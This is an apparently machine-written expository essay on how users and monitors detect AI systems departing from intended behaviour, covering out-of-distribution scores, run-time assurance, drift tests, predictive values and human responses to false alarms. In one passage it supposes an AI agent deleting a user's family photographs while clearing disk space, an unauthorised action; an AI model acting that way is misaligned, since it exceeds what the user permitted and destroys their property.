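# How Users Can Tell That an AI System Is Departing from Its Intended Behaviour

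## What counts as a departure, and the steps between a fault and a user's response

An AI system can go wrong during use. A part may break, the conditions may differ from any that the developers tested, or the system may do something its user never asked for. Engineers have long tried to alert the person in charge to such problems. Cockpits have warning lights, hospital monitors beep when an electrode comes loose, and partly automated cars signal the driver to take the wheel. Language models and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or sending messages) now have similar features. Some display a confidence score next to an answer, some show a running record of the agent's steps, and some stop for the user's approval before an action.

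An indicator is anything that shows a user the state of the system. Many indicators rely on a monitor, a component that checks the system's inputs, internal state, outputs or actions for signs of trouble. Indicators and monitors help only if the user sees the signal, understands it and responds in time. Research on this problem goes back decades in fields including aviation and nuclear power, and it uses words like "failure" and "error" in several incompatible ways.

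### Intended behaviour

The intended behaviour of a system is what the people responsible for it, or the person using it, mean it to do. A specification, which is a written account of what the system does and within what limits, can define this behaviour. The operating context, meaning the conditions for which the makers designed and tested the system, can also define it, as can the request the user has just made. For automated vehicles, the usual term for the operating context is operational design domain, which includes road type, weather, traffic and time of day.

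All of these usually agree, but they can conflict. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mention medical infusion pumps, which have fixed dose ranges and flow rates. A pump that rejects a nurse's entry above its range follows its specification but goes against the user's request, and most people would call that correct. They also describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over when rain cuts visibility or a sensor fails. If a family starts using the car to transport children, it may still match its specification exactly, but it is outside its operating context.

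The remaining conflict, in which the specification permits something the user did not want, matters most for AI agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space by clearing out old downloads, and the agent also deletes a folder of family photographs. The agent broke no rule, because its specification allows it to delete any file in the account.

The road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" addresses part of this problem, the hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the standard separates insufficiencies of specification, where the designers wrote down the wrong thing, from insufficiencies of performance, where the car falls short of what they wrote down. A monitor that compares the car with its specification can catch only insufficiencies of performance.

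### Four kinds of departure

A departure is any malfunction, any use outside the operating context, or any action that the user did not authorise. Malfunctions cover two situations that look very different to the user, so it is more useful to count four kinds of departure.

In a malfunction proper, part of the system has stopped working, such as a sensor or a service. When a system is used outside its operating context, everything may work as built, but nobody has tested it under those conditions. An ordinary error is a wrong answer given inside the operating context while every part is working, and any statistical model will give some share of wrong answers. An unauthorised action may be done competently, but the user never permitted it, as with the deletion of the photographs.

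Engineering definitions of failure cover only some of these departures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary standard in which a failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. A fault is an underlying defect that can produce a failure. By that definition, the agent that deleted the photographs did not fail, because it stayed within its specified limits. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines failure more broadly, as deviation from "the correct service", and counts both an unreachable service and a text with the wrong meaning as failures.

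Anyone can see that a service is unreachable, but a wrong text can look just like a right one. A departure with no sign visible to the user is called a silent failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any outward sign. Participants often felt highly confident while missing the silent defects.

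The division into four kinds runs into trouble with a case like the following. A developer tests a model that reads chest X-rays on images from one make of scanner. The hospital buys another make, and the readings stay correct. Nothing has broken and no reading is wrong, yet the model is outside its operating context. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the puzzle a precise form. Write f(x) for a model's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) for the true answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

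D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An ideal error monitor raises an alarm for every input outside D_f and for no other. Many monitors instead look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the developer used to train the model. An ideal monitor of this kind raises an alarm for every input outside D_ID, the set of familiar inputs. D_ID and D_f overlap but are not the same. If the system answers correctly on an unfamiliar input, as with the new scanner, the monitor raises a needless alarm and the hospital loses a good reading. A wrong answer on a familiar input is more dangerous because the monitor raises no alarm.

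Familiarity is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of a set of small everyday photographs. When they raised the brightness in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step the classifier was still right on most of the pictures, and it is unclear whether they should count as out-of-distribution.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. That seems right in a laboratory with labelled test images, but nobody at the hospital has the true answer for today's patient, and a run of good readings on the new scanner is weaker evidence than a proper test. It therefore makes sense to treat the new scanner as a departure even while the readings are correct. It would be accurate to tell the radiologist that nobody has tested the model on this machine,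 but false to say that the reading is probably wrong.

A model can err even under approved conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the operational design domain (the conditions approved for use) from the region familiar to the model and from the regions where the model errs because of its structure or training. For example, a manufacturer could approve a scanner even though the training data included no images from it.

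### Who is in a position to notice

Several people might spot a departure, and the end user is often not the best placed of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. In its hospital examples, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a clinical safety officer reviews error trends, and a system designer watches for drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as conditions change. One person can hold more than one of these roles.

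Who can see a departure depends on its kind. Suppose a model's error rate rises gradually from 3% to 5% (invented figures). A radiologist who reads a hundred scans meets about two extra errors and has no reason to suspect a trend. The hospital that deploys the model can find the change in its totals, if it keeps them, and the developer can find it in data from many hospitals. Unauthorised actions are easier for the user to recognise than for the developer. The user knows whether she asked for her photographs to be deleted, but on the developer's servers the deletion may look like a task that was completed normally. If the developer's logs record a fault but the user cannot see them, the failure is still silent for her.

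### Alarms about the world and alarms about the automation

Much of the research on alarms concerns events in the world, such as a patient's heart rate rising too high or another aircraft coming too close. Alarms can also concern the automated system itself. Hospital monitors produce both types, and the second is common. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 monitor alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor cannot register a vital sign, typically because of a presumed sensor fault. (Their counts by type add up to about 3,300 more than the total, but this barely changes the share.) *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that 71.5% of 6,571 alarms were technical.

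Findings from these wards do not apply directly to AI systems. A monitor can easily detect a loose electrode because the signal disappears, but a language model's wrong answer causes no such loss, so a monitor has to rely on subtler evidence. Checking is also harder. A nurse who doubts a heart-rate alarm can look at the patient, but someone who doubts an AI summary of a long contract may have to read the contract.

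*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most studies comparing false alarms with misses used difficult detection tasks, so their results may not hold where people can easily see every object and every mistake. The response to an alarm also depends on what the alarm is about. A nurse responding to an alarm about a patient treats the patient and leaves the monitor running, but a user responding to an alarm about the automation may have to stop trusting its output and take over the work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that operators who take over can be slower or less accurate than when they do the same task with no automation at all.

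The load on attention probably does carry over. At the two busier Swedish departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average, and a person has to hear each one before knowing what it is about.

The vocabulary for counting alarms works for both types, but the terms refer to different things in each. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* applies it to an AI that checks pills for dispensing errors. A hit is an error that the AI flags, a miss is an error it lets through, a false alarm is a flag on a correct pill, and a correct rejection is a correct pill with no flag. For departures of the AI itself, a hit is a departure that the monitor warns about, a miss is a departure without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning when there is no departure. So a pill checker that passes a wrong tablet has missed a dispensing error and also made an ordinary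 error of its own, which a separate monitor may or may not catch.

The base rate is how often departures occur among all the cases monitored. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong, a base rate of 2%. A monitor flags 18 of the 20 wrong answers (18 hits and 2 misses) and 49 of the 980 sound ones. It has caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound answers, but 49 of its 67 alarms are false. The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate.

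### From detection to action

A hit helps only if the user can act on it. The monitor has to detect the departure, the indicator has to show it, and the user has to notice the indicator, interpret it correctly and act in time. Each step can fail for its own reasons. Gaube and colleagues list similar preconditions: the relevant information has to be available, and people have to detect and interpret it. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a feasible intervention. A cue can arrive too late or sit in a badly designed display. A user can dismiss a warning as a glitch, or understand it but have no stop button.

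The losses multiply. The figures in this table are invented, and for simplicity they assume that the indicator always shows what the monitor detects.

| Step | Chance of success, given success at the step before | Share of all departures that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the departure | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Indicator shows it | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| User notices | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| User interprets it correctly | 0.8 | 0.58 |
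| User acts in time | 0.7 | 0.40 |

Each step succeeds at least 70% of the time, but 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 is about 0.40, so about six departures in ten get no timely response by this route. The table says "given" because the 0.7 is the chance of acting in time among users who have already noticed and understood the warning. If 40% of all participants in an experiment intervened, that figure already includes the losses at earlier steps, and multiplying it by the earlier probabilities would count those losses twice.

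In this example, improving the last step would help more than improving the monitor. A perfect monitor would raise the total from 0.40 to only 0.45, while raising the last step from 0.7 to 0.9, perhaps by giving users more time, would bring it to 0.52. Real cases are messier, since a user may notice a fault without a monitor's help, and a departure that is hard to detect may also be hard to interpret.

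Studies often measure just one part of the sequence. Johansson and colleagues found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge the most severe clinical alarms and 132 seconds to acknowledge less severe ones. Those times don't measure whether staff read the alarm correctly or did the right thing next.

Unlike the others, the last step requires power over the system as well as knowledge of it. Overseeing a system means watching what it does and judging whether that is acceptable, while controlling it means being able to constrain, change or stop it. Gaube and colleagues count intervention as part of oversight, but Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures. They associate oversight mainly with detection, later correction and governance, though they add that oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some means of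 control. The narrower meaning of "oversight" is clearer here, although laws that mandate "human oversight" may require both oversight and control.

Control and oversight can exist without each other. A car's fuel injection is controlled automatically, too fast for any person to supervise as it happens. A user who can read an agent's activity record but cannot interrupt the agent has oversight without control. Manheim and Homewood also describe a driverless car whose failsafe is to pull over and wait for instructions. A passenger will notice that the car has stopped, but if it is out on deliveries with nobody inside, the failsafe can work and the car may still sit at the roadside without anyone knowing that something went wrong.

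## How a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs and drift

A monitor rarely has the correct answer to compare with the model's, so it relies on indirect evidence. It can check whether conditions match those the makers approved, whether an input resembles the training data, or whether the model's internal numbers look as they usually do when the model is right. It can also compare recent inputs with those from when the makers tested the system.

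### Checking the operating context

The simplest monitors compare measurements with fixed limits. A delivery robot, for example, might stop when its speed passes a limit, a rain sensor triggers, it leaves the mapped area, or a camera sends no picture for half a second. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes using such checks on the range and frequency of inputs to confirm that operating conditions match training conditions.

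In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their rules accept an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, approaches at a vertical angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and rolls no more than 10 degrees to either side, with similar limits on three other angles. In a real aircraft, these values would come from instruments such as GPS, so the check would not depend on the picture or the model. Engineers can also verify rules like these in advance, which is much harder for a neural network.

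A rule-based monitor can check only conditions that someone has written down and a sensor can measure. The approved conditions for the runway model included clear daylight and no fog, but the images came without weather records, so the monitor could check only the geometry. It would accept an approach through fog if the angle was right. In interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), practitioners named missing conditions for run-time checks as a difficulty, and four of them could not see inside the model.

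### Run-time assurance

A system needs a way to respond when a check fails. In run-time assurance, a mechanism overrides the main controller whenever its commands would make the system unsafe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches control to the backup when the system gets close to an unsafe region.

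The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define two sets of states for this purpose. The constraint set, C_A, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The safe set, C_S, lies inside it and contains the states from which the controller can go on obeying the rules indefinitely:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

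Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in C_A, but no brakes can stop it in time. A monitor that waits for a rule to be broken therefore acts too late. The right moment is easy to calculate for a car, because a car at speed v that brakes at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 100 miles per hour (44.7 metres per second) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres. The backup has to take over while the car is still farther than that from the wall, with some allowance for delay.

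The US Air Force has had a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor shouted over the radio. In this case the unverified controller was the human pilot, and the warnings worked as designed but could not have helped because he was unconscious. The system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

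*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the switch run correctly in every control cycle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup.

A more basic limit is that the method needs a measurable definition of safety and a working fallback. An aircraft has an altimeter and a standard recovery manoeuvre, but a model that reads chest X-rays has no comparable measure of safety. No simple verified program can read X-rays in its place either, so the only fallback is usually a radiologist.

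### Scoring a single input

Nobody can write a rule that defines a normal chest X-ray by its pixels. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that when designers have only samples and no safety specification, the monitor has to analyse the samples and predict whether the current input is safe. Most out-of-distribution detectors make this prediction by reducing each input to a single numerical score and comparing it with a threshold.

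The oldest of the common scores uses the model's own output. An image classifier gives each possible class a raw number called a logit, written f_i(x) for class i and input x. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed taking the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

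MSP(x) = max_y [ e^{f_y(x)} / Σ_i e^{f_i(x)} ]

If the classifier's highest class probability is low, no class stands out and the monitor flags the input. This probability is a poor guide by itself. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%, and its wrong answers on real digits averaged 86%. The method works because right answers tend to score even higher. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one scored higher 97% of the time for digits and 87% of the time for a harder task with 100 classes of photograph (guessing would give 50%). The score therefore helps a monitor rank inputs, but a user who saw "91%" on the screen would probably be misled.

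Softmax also throws information away. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits 12, 4 and 3 for one image and 9, 1 and 0 for another. Each logit in the second set is 3 lower, and softmax gives exactly the same result for both, a maximum of 0.9995. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall level of the logits with a quantity called energy:

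E(x) = −T · log Σ_i e^{f_i(x)/T}

T is the temperature, a setting equal to 1 here. The two images now get energies of about −12 and −9. Training tends to lower the energy of the kind of data the model has seen, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had maximum softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

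Another family of scores looks one step earlier in the network. Before it computes logits, a classifier represents the input as a long list of numbers called features, e(x). From the training data one can calculate the average features μ_c for each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then:

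M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the closest class centre, in units of the usual spread. Suppose one feature typically varies by 3 units and another, unrelated one by 0.5. Being 3 units from the centre on the first feature adds 1 to the squared distance, while being 3 units away on the second adds 36.

These scores work best on inputs that are obviously wrong. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested several of them on medical models, including a skin-lesion classifier that labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. With a threshold that let 95% of ordinary skin images through, the Mahalanobis score flagged all of the faces and 99.8% of a set of everyday pictures. It flagged only about 10% of skin images from a different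 dataset, even though the classifier's accuracy on them fell from 92% to 74%. The energy score, used without extra training, flagged none of the faces.

The detector is weakest when a patient's phone camera renders lesions a little differently from the clinic's. She can't see this problem herself, as she could if she had uploaded a picture of her face by accident.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, developers score ordinary inputs that they did not use for training and sort the scores. If 95% of ordinary inputs must pass, they place the threshold between the most unusual 5% and the rest. With 1,000 ordinary scans, it falls between the 50th and 51st most unusual scores.

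If the threshold passes 95% of ordinary scans, a clinic that reads 200 ordinary scans a day will see about 10 of them falsely flagged. A threshold that passes 99% would cut this to about 2 a day, but it would also let more unfamiliar scans through.

The developers cannot calculate the number of misses in the same way, because it depends on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has collected yet. Published miss rates vary widely for this reason. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported that its method cut the share of unfamiliar images that slipped through from 34.7% to 4.3%, with 95% of ordinary images passing. On a different set of benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found average miss rates of 51% for the softmax score and 33% for energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested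 scores based on the model's output on 14 image models and found that more than 60% of the unfamiliar images got through on average. With this much variation, a miss rate from one benchmark is a weak basis for a promise to users. The figures come from different models and images, so they do not show that detectors have become worse.

### Drift across many inputs

A single score is little help in detecting gradual change. If a hospital's scanner slowly loses contrast, each image may look acceptable while the collection as a whole moves away from the data the developers tested the model on. The hospital can detect this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections of numbers could plausibly have come from the same source.

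A standard one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_ref(s) be the share of scans in a reference collection that score below s, and F_now(s) the same share for recent scans. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

D = max_s | F_ref(s) − F_now(s) |

With n reference scans and m recent ones, a gap larger than about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) would arise less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

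Suppose 5% of the hospital's 1,000 reference scans fall below the monitor's threshold, but 12% of new scans do. If that is the largest gap between the two distributions, D is 0.07. After one day, with 200 new scans, D would have to exceed 0.105, so the test gives no alarm. After five days, with 1,000 new scans, the gap is the same size but D only has to exceed 0.061, so the test gives an alarm.

The alarm does not identify individual misreadings. About 120 of the week's 1,000 scans fell below the threshold, compared with the 50 expected in a normal week. The test provides no way to distinguish the extra 70 from the rest, and the model may have read all 120 correctly. A drift alarm is therefore more useful to the clinical safety officer, who can order a review, than to the radiologist reading one patient's scan. Users of a hosted model can run similar tests on its answers.

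A hospital that runs a drift test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. The test's formula treats scans as independent, so it overstates the evidence from several scans of the same patient, which resemble one another. If the hospital compares each week only with the week before, a slow decline may never produce a gap large enough to trigger an alarm. A test on inputs also cannot detect a change in the correct answers, such as when doctors revise the definition of a disease but the scans stay the same.

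Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition that avoids the last problem. A set of inputs counts as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a level chosen in advance. The definition applies only to sets of inputs, not to a single image. It is based on accuracy, which is what the hospital cares about, but using it requires somebody to establish the true answers for a sample of recent scans.

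### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one, as with the new scanner in the hospital. Guérin and colleagues therefore tested how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch a model's errors. They combined ordinary test images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones, which showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained changes designed to cause errors. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that always told the two groups apart. On new kinds of object, where the model is bound to be wrong, this detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It did worse on the other sets.

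Those experiments probably overstate how useful the detector is, because unfamiliar images were far more common in them than in most real work. If 10 of 1,000 inputs show something outside the model's classes, the model will get all 10 wrong. If it also gets 5% of the other 990 wrong, it will make about 50 more errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would then catch 10 of about 60 errors, or 17%.

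*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) follows Guérin and colleagues in judging monitors by the errors they catch. This changes which monitors look good. When Guérin and colleagues compared six, the one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. They also improved that monitor slightly by changing the data it learns from. Developers usually teach a monitor what is normal from all the training data, including examples that the model gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

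Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that the usual scores do not measure unfamiliarity. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and the softmax score measures how uncertain the model is about which known class to choose. An unfamiliar input need not change either score. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. A monitor can also wrongly flag a familiar photograph that contains two objects, because the model may be uncertain which of two correct labels to choose.

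The two objections can conflict. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, passed as familiar. They count this as a failure. But SNLI contains the same kind of question as the training data, so the model may have answered many of the examples correctly, and Guérin and colleagues want a monitor to pass inputs that the model answers correctly.

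Li and colleagues also examine the obvious fixes, such as adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a model to be unsure about a large collection of odd images lowered its accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images by more than 10%. Using larger models improved detection only slowly. They also trained a detector on the features of the largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, using labelled examples of both new and old images from a difficult benchmark. Given one image of each kind, the detector still ranked the pair in the wrong order more than 5% of the time.

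Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with how probable an input is under the training data, which may answer this objection. Li and colleagues reply that this probability is also the wrong quantity. Deciding whether an input came from a different distribution requires comparing its probability under the training data with its probability under that other distribution, which nobody knows in advance. Their argument seems sound to me as a matter of probability. It rules out a general guarantee, but detectors could still work for particular, foreseeable changes such as fog or a dirty lens.

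### Monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, give the best recent defence of detectors for unfamiliar inputs. They use the term only for monitors that examine the input and ignore the model's features and outputs. Much of the criticism from Li and colleagues therefore does not apply to these monitors, because it concerns detectors built on a classifier's features and outputs. Dario and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs are rare, so a system can reject them as a precaution with little loss, even when the model would have coped.

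Their runway experiment tests this. Besides the rules about the aircraft's position, they used an input monitor that measures four properties of each image, including its brightness and the amount of edge detail, and rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training. A third monitor records the range of internal values the model produced on training images it got right, and rejects any image that produces values outside that range. The model made an error on about 202 of every 1,000 test images. The last column of the table comes from dividing the published figures.

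| Monitor | Errors caught per 1,000 images | Good images rejected per 1,000 | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position rules | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| Input properties | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Model's internal values | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 311 good images in every 1,000. Dario and colleagues call this insufficient for safety-critical use. A monitor that rejected images at random would find errors in 20% of them, and the last column shows that the position rules and the input monitor did hardly better. But neither looks for errors directly, and an aircraft at the wrong angle is outside the approved conditions even if the model finds the runway. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) found a similar gap in drones, where some monitors scored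 well on individual measures but did little for the safety of the whole system.

The input monitor did better when Dario and colleagues added strong fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the images. In heavy fog it caught 281 of the 293 errors per 1,000 images, though it also rejected 666 of the 707 images that the model got right. In light fog it caught only 89 of 242 errors.

Frosted-glass blur was harder to detect. At medium strength, it raised errors from 202 to 386 per 1,000 images, and the input monitor caught 60 of them. The monitor rejected 194 images per 1,000, compared with 191 when the images were clean, so an operator tracking the daily share of rejected images would have seen almost no change while errors nearly doubled. A two-sample test on the four properties might have done better, because it can detect a shift that leaves most images on the same side of the threshold.

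## What an alarm is worth, and how people respond to false alarms and misses

Together, the three runway monitors rejected about three good images for every error they caught, even though the model made an error on one image in five. In most uses of AI, departures are probably much rarer, so a larger share of the alarms from a monitor of the same quality would be false.

### Why most alarms about rare departures are false

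The positive predictive value (PPV), or the share of alarms that are true, depends on the base rate b and on two properties of the monitor. The hit rate h is the share of departures that it catches, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. True alarms make up a share hb of all cases, and false alarms make up a share f(1 − b). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the true alarms by all the alarms:

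PPV = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of departures and wrongly flags 1% of normal cases. If it checks 100,000 cases and 100 of them are departures, it catches 95 departures but also flags 999 normal cases. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are true. If departures are ten times as common, the same monitor gives 950 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about 49% are true.

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate of departures. If one case in 1,000 is a departure, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of normal cases has a false-alarm rate about ten times too high.

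The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct:

NPV = (1 − f)(1 − b) / ((1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − h)b)

In the first example, the monitor stays silent in 98,906 cases and is wrong in 5 of them, an NPV of 99.995%. But a user with no monitor who assumed everything was fine would already be right 99.9% of the time.

People find these calculations much easier with counts than with percentages. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians worked out predictive values for four diagnostic problems. The physicians got 10% of the answers right when given probabilities and 46% when given counts.

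### Moving the threshold

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of this trade-off, describes the monitor's scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for normal cases and one for departures. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations (the curves' width), is the sensitivity, written d′. A monitor with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′.

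The monitor in the example has a d′ of about 4, if its two curves are equally wide. The table shows what it would do at four thresholds with 100,000 cases and 100 departures.

| Threshold | Departures caught | Departures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Low (as in the example) | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
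| Very high | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one removes about 900 false alarms but adds 14 misses. That might be a good trade-off for a spelling checker and a terrible one for a monitor of insulin doses. Some designs show several levels of likelihood instead of a single alarm, which makes the choice of threshold less stark. The table doesn't account for users, who may respond differently to an alarm that is true 9% of the time than to one that is true 45% of the time.

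### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to alarm systems in papers from 2001 and 2004. Compliance means acting as though something is wrong when the alarm sounds. Reliance means acting as though nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent. A nurse who hurries to the bedside when a monitor beeps is complying, and one who does paperwork because the monitor is quiet is relying on it.

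*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes how a rational user would respond to an alarm system. Compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, should depend on the positive predictive value, or how often alarms are true. Reliance, which means taking no action while the alarm is silent, should depend on the negative predictive value, or how often there is no problem when the alarm is silent. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance.

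*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 undergraduates, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for values outside a permitted range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no help, while the others heard a synthetic voice that announced failures. One version of the voice was always right. A false-alarm-prone version announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a miss-prone version announced only 8 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

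Misses affected only reliance. Students whose voice alarm sometimes missed failures responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students whose alarm was always right (0.41 seconds). But they often overruled its silence and caught nearly all the failures it missed.

False alarms affected both responses. Students with the false-alarm-prone voice took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no voice took 0.91 seconds to respond to comparable failures. The students with the false-alarm-prone voice also did poorly at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded in a trial, probably because they were still watching the gauge. They did not need to watch it while the voice was silent, because this voice never missed a failure.

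But the false-alarm-prone voice was an extreme case. It spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, and each alarm raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%. The students had just eight silent trials in which to learn that silence was safe. The groups were also very small, at about eight people each.

An earlier experiment tracked where people looked and used alerts that made fewer mistakes. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets on the ground and watch the aircraft's gauges for ten failures. One version of the alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while another gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

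When an alert sounded during a busy period, pilots with the miss-prone alert looked at the gauges after 4 seconds on average. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds, almost as long as the 19 seconds that pilots without alerts took to look after a failure. During quiet periods, pilots with the miss-prone alert spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no alert and 6% for those with a perfect one. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert spent 11%, which was not reliably different from having no alert, even though their alert had missed only one failure.

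Wiczorek and colleagues then tested whether the same pattern appears when a system makes both kinds of mistake and neither is extreme. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, each shown for two seconds. Before each grid, a red cue indicated that a 3 was present and a green cue indicated that it was not. In two groups, red cues were correct 90% of the time, while green cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. In the other two groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time and the accuracy of the red cues varied. Every student also did some blocks without cues, so the researchers could measure how much each colour changed a student's willingness to report a 3.

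The quality of the red cues affected students' reliance on the green ones. Students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were correct in both cases. The quality of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones, but with so few students in each group, a small effect of misses on compliance could have gone unnoticed.

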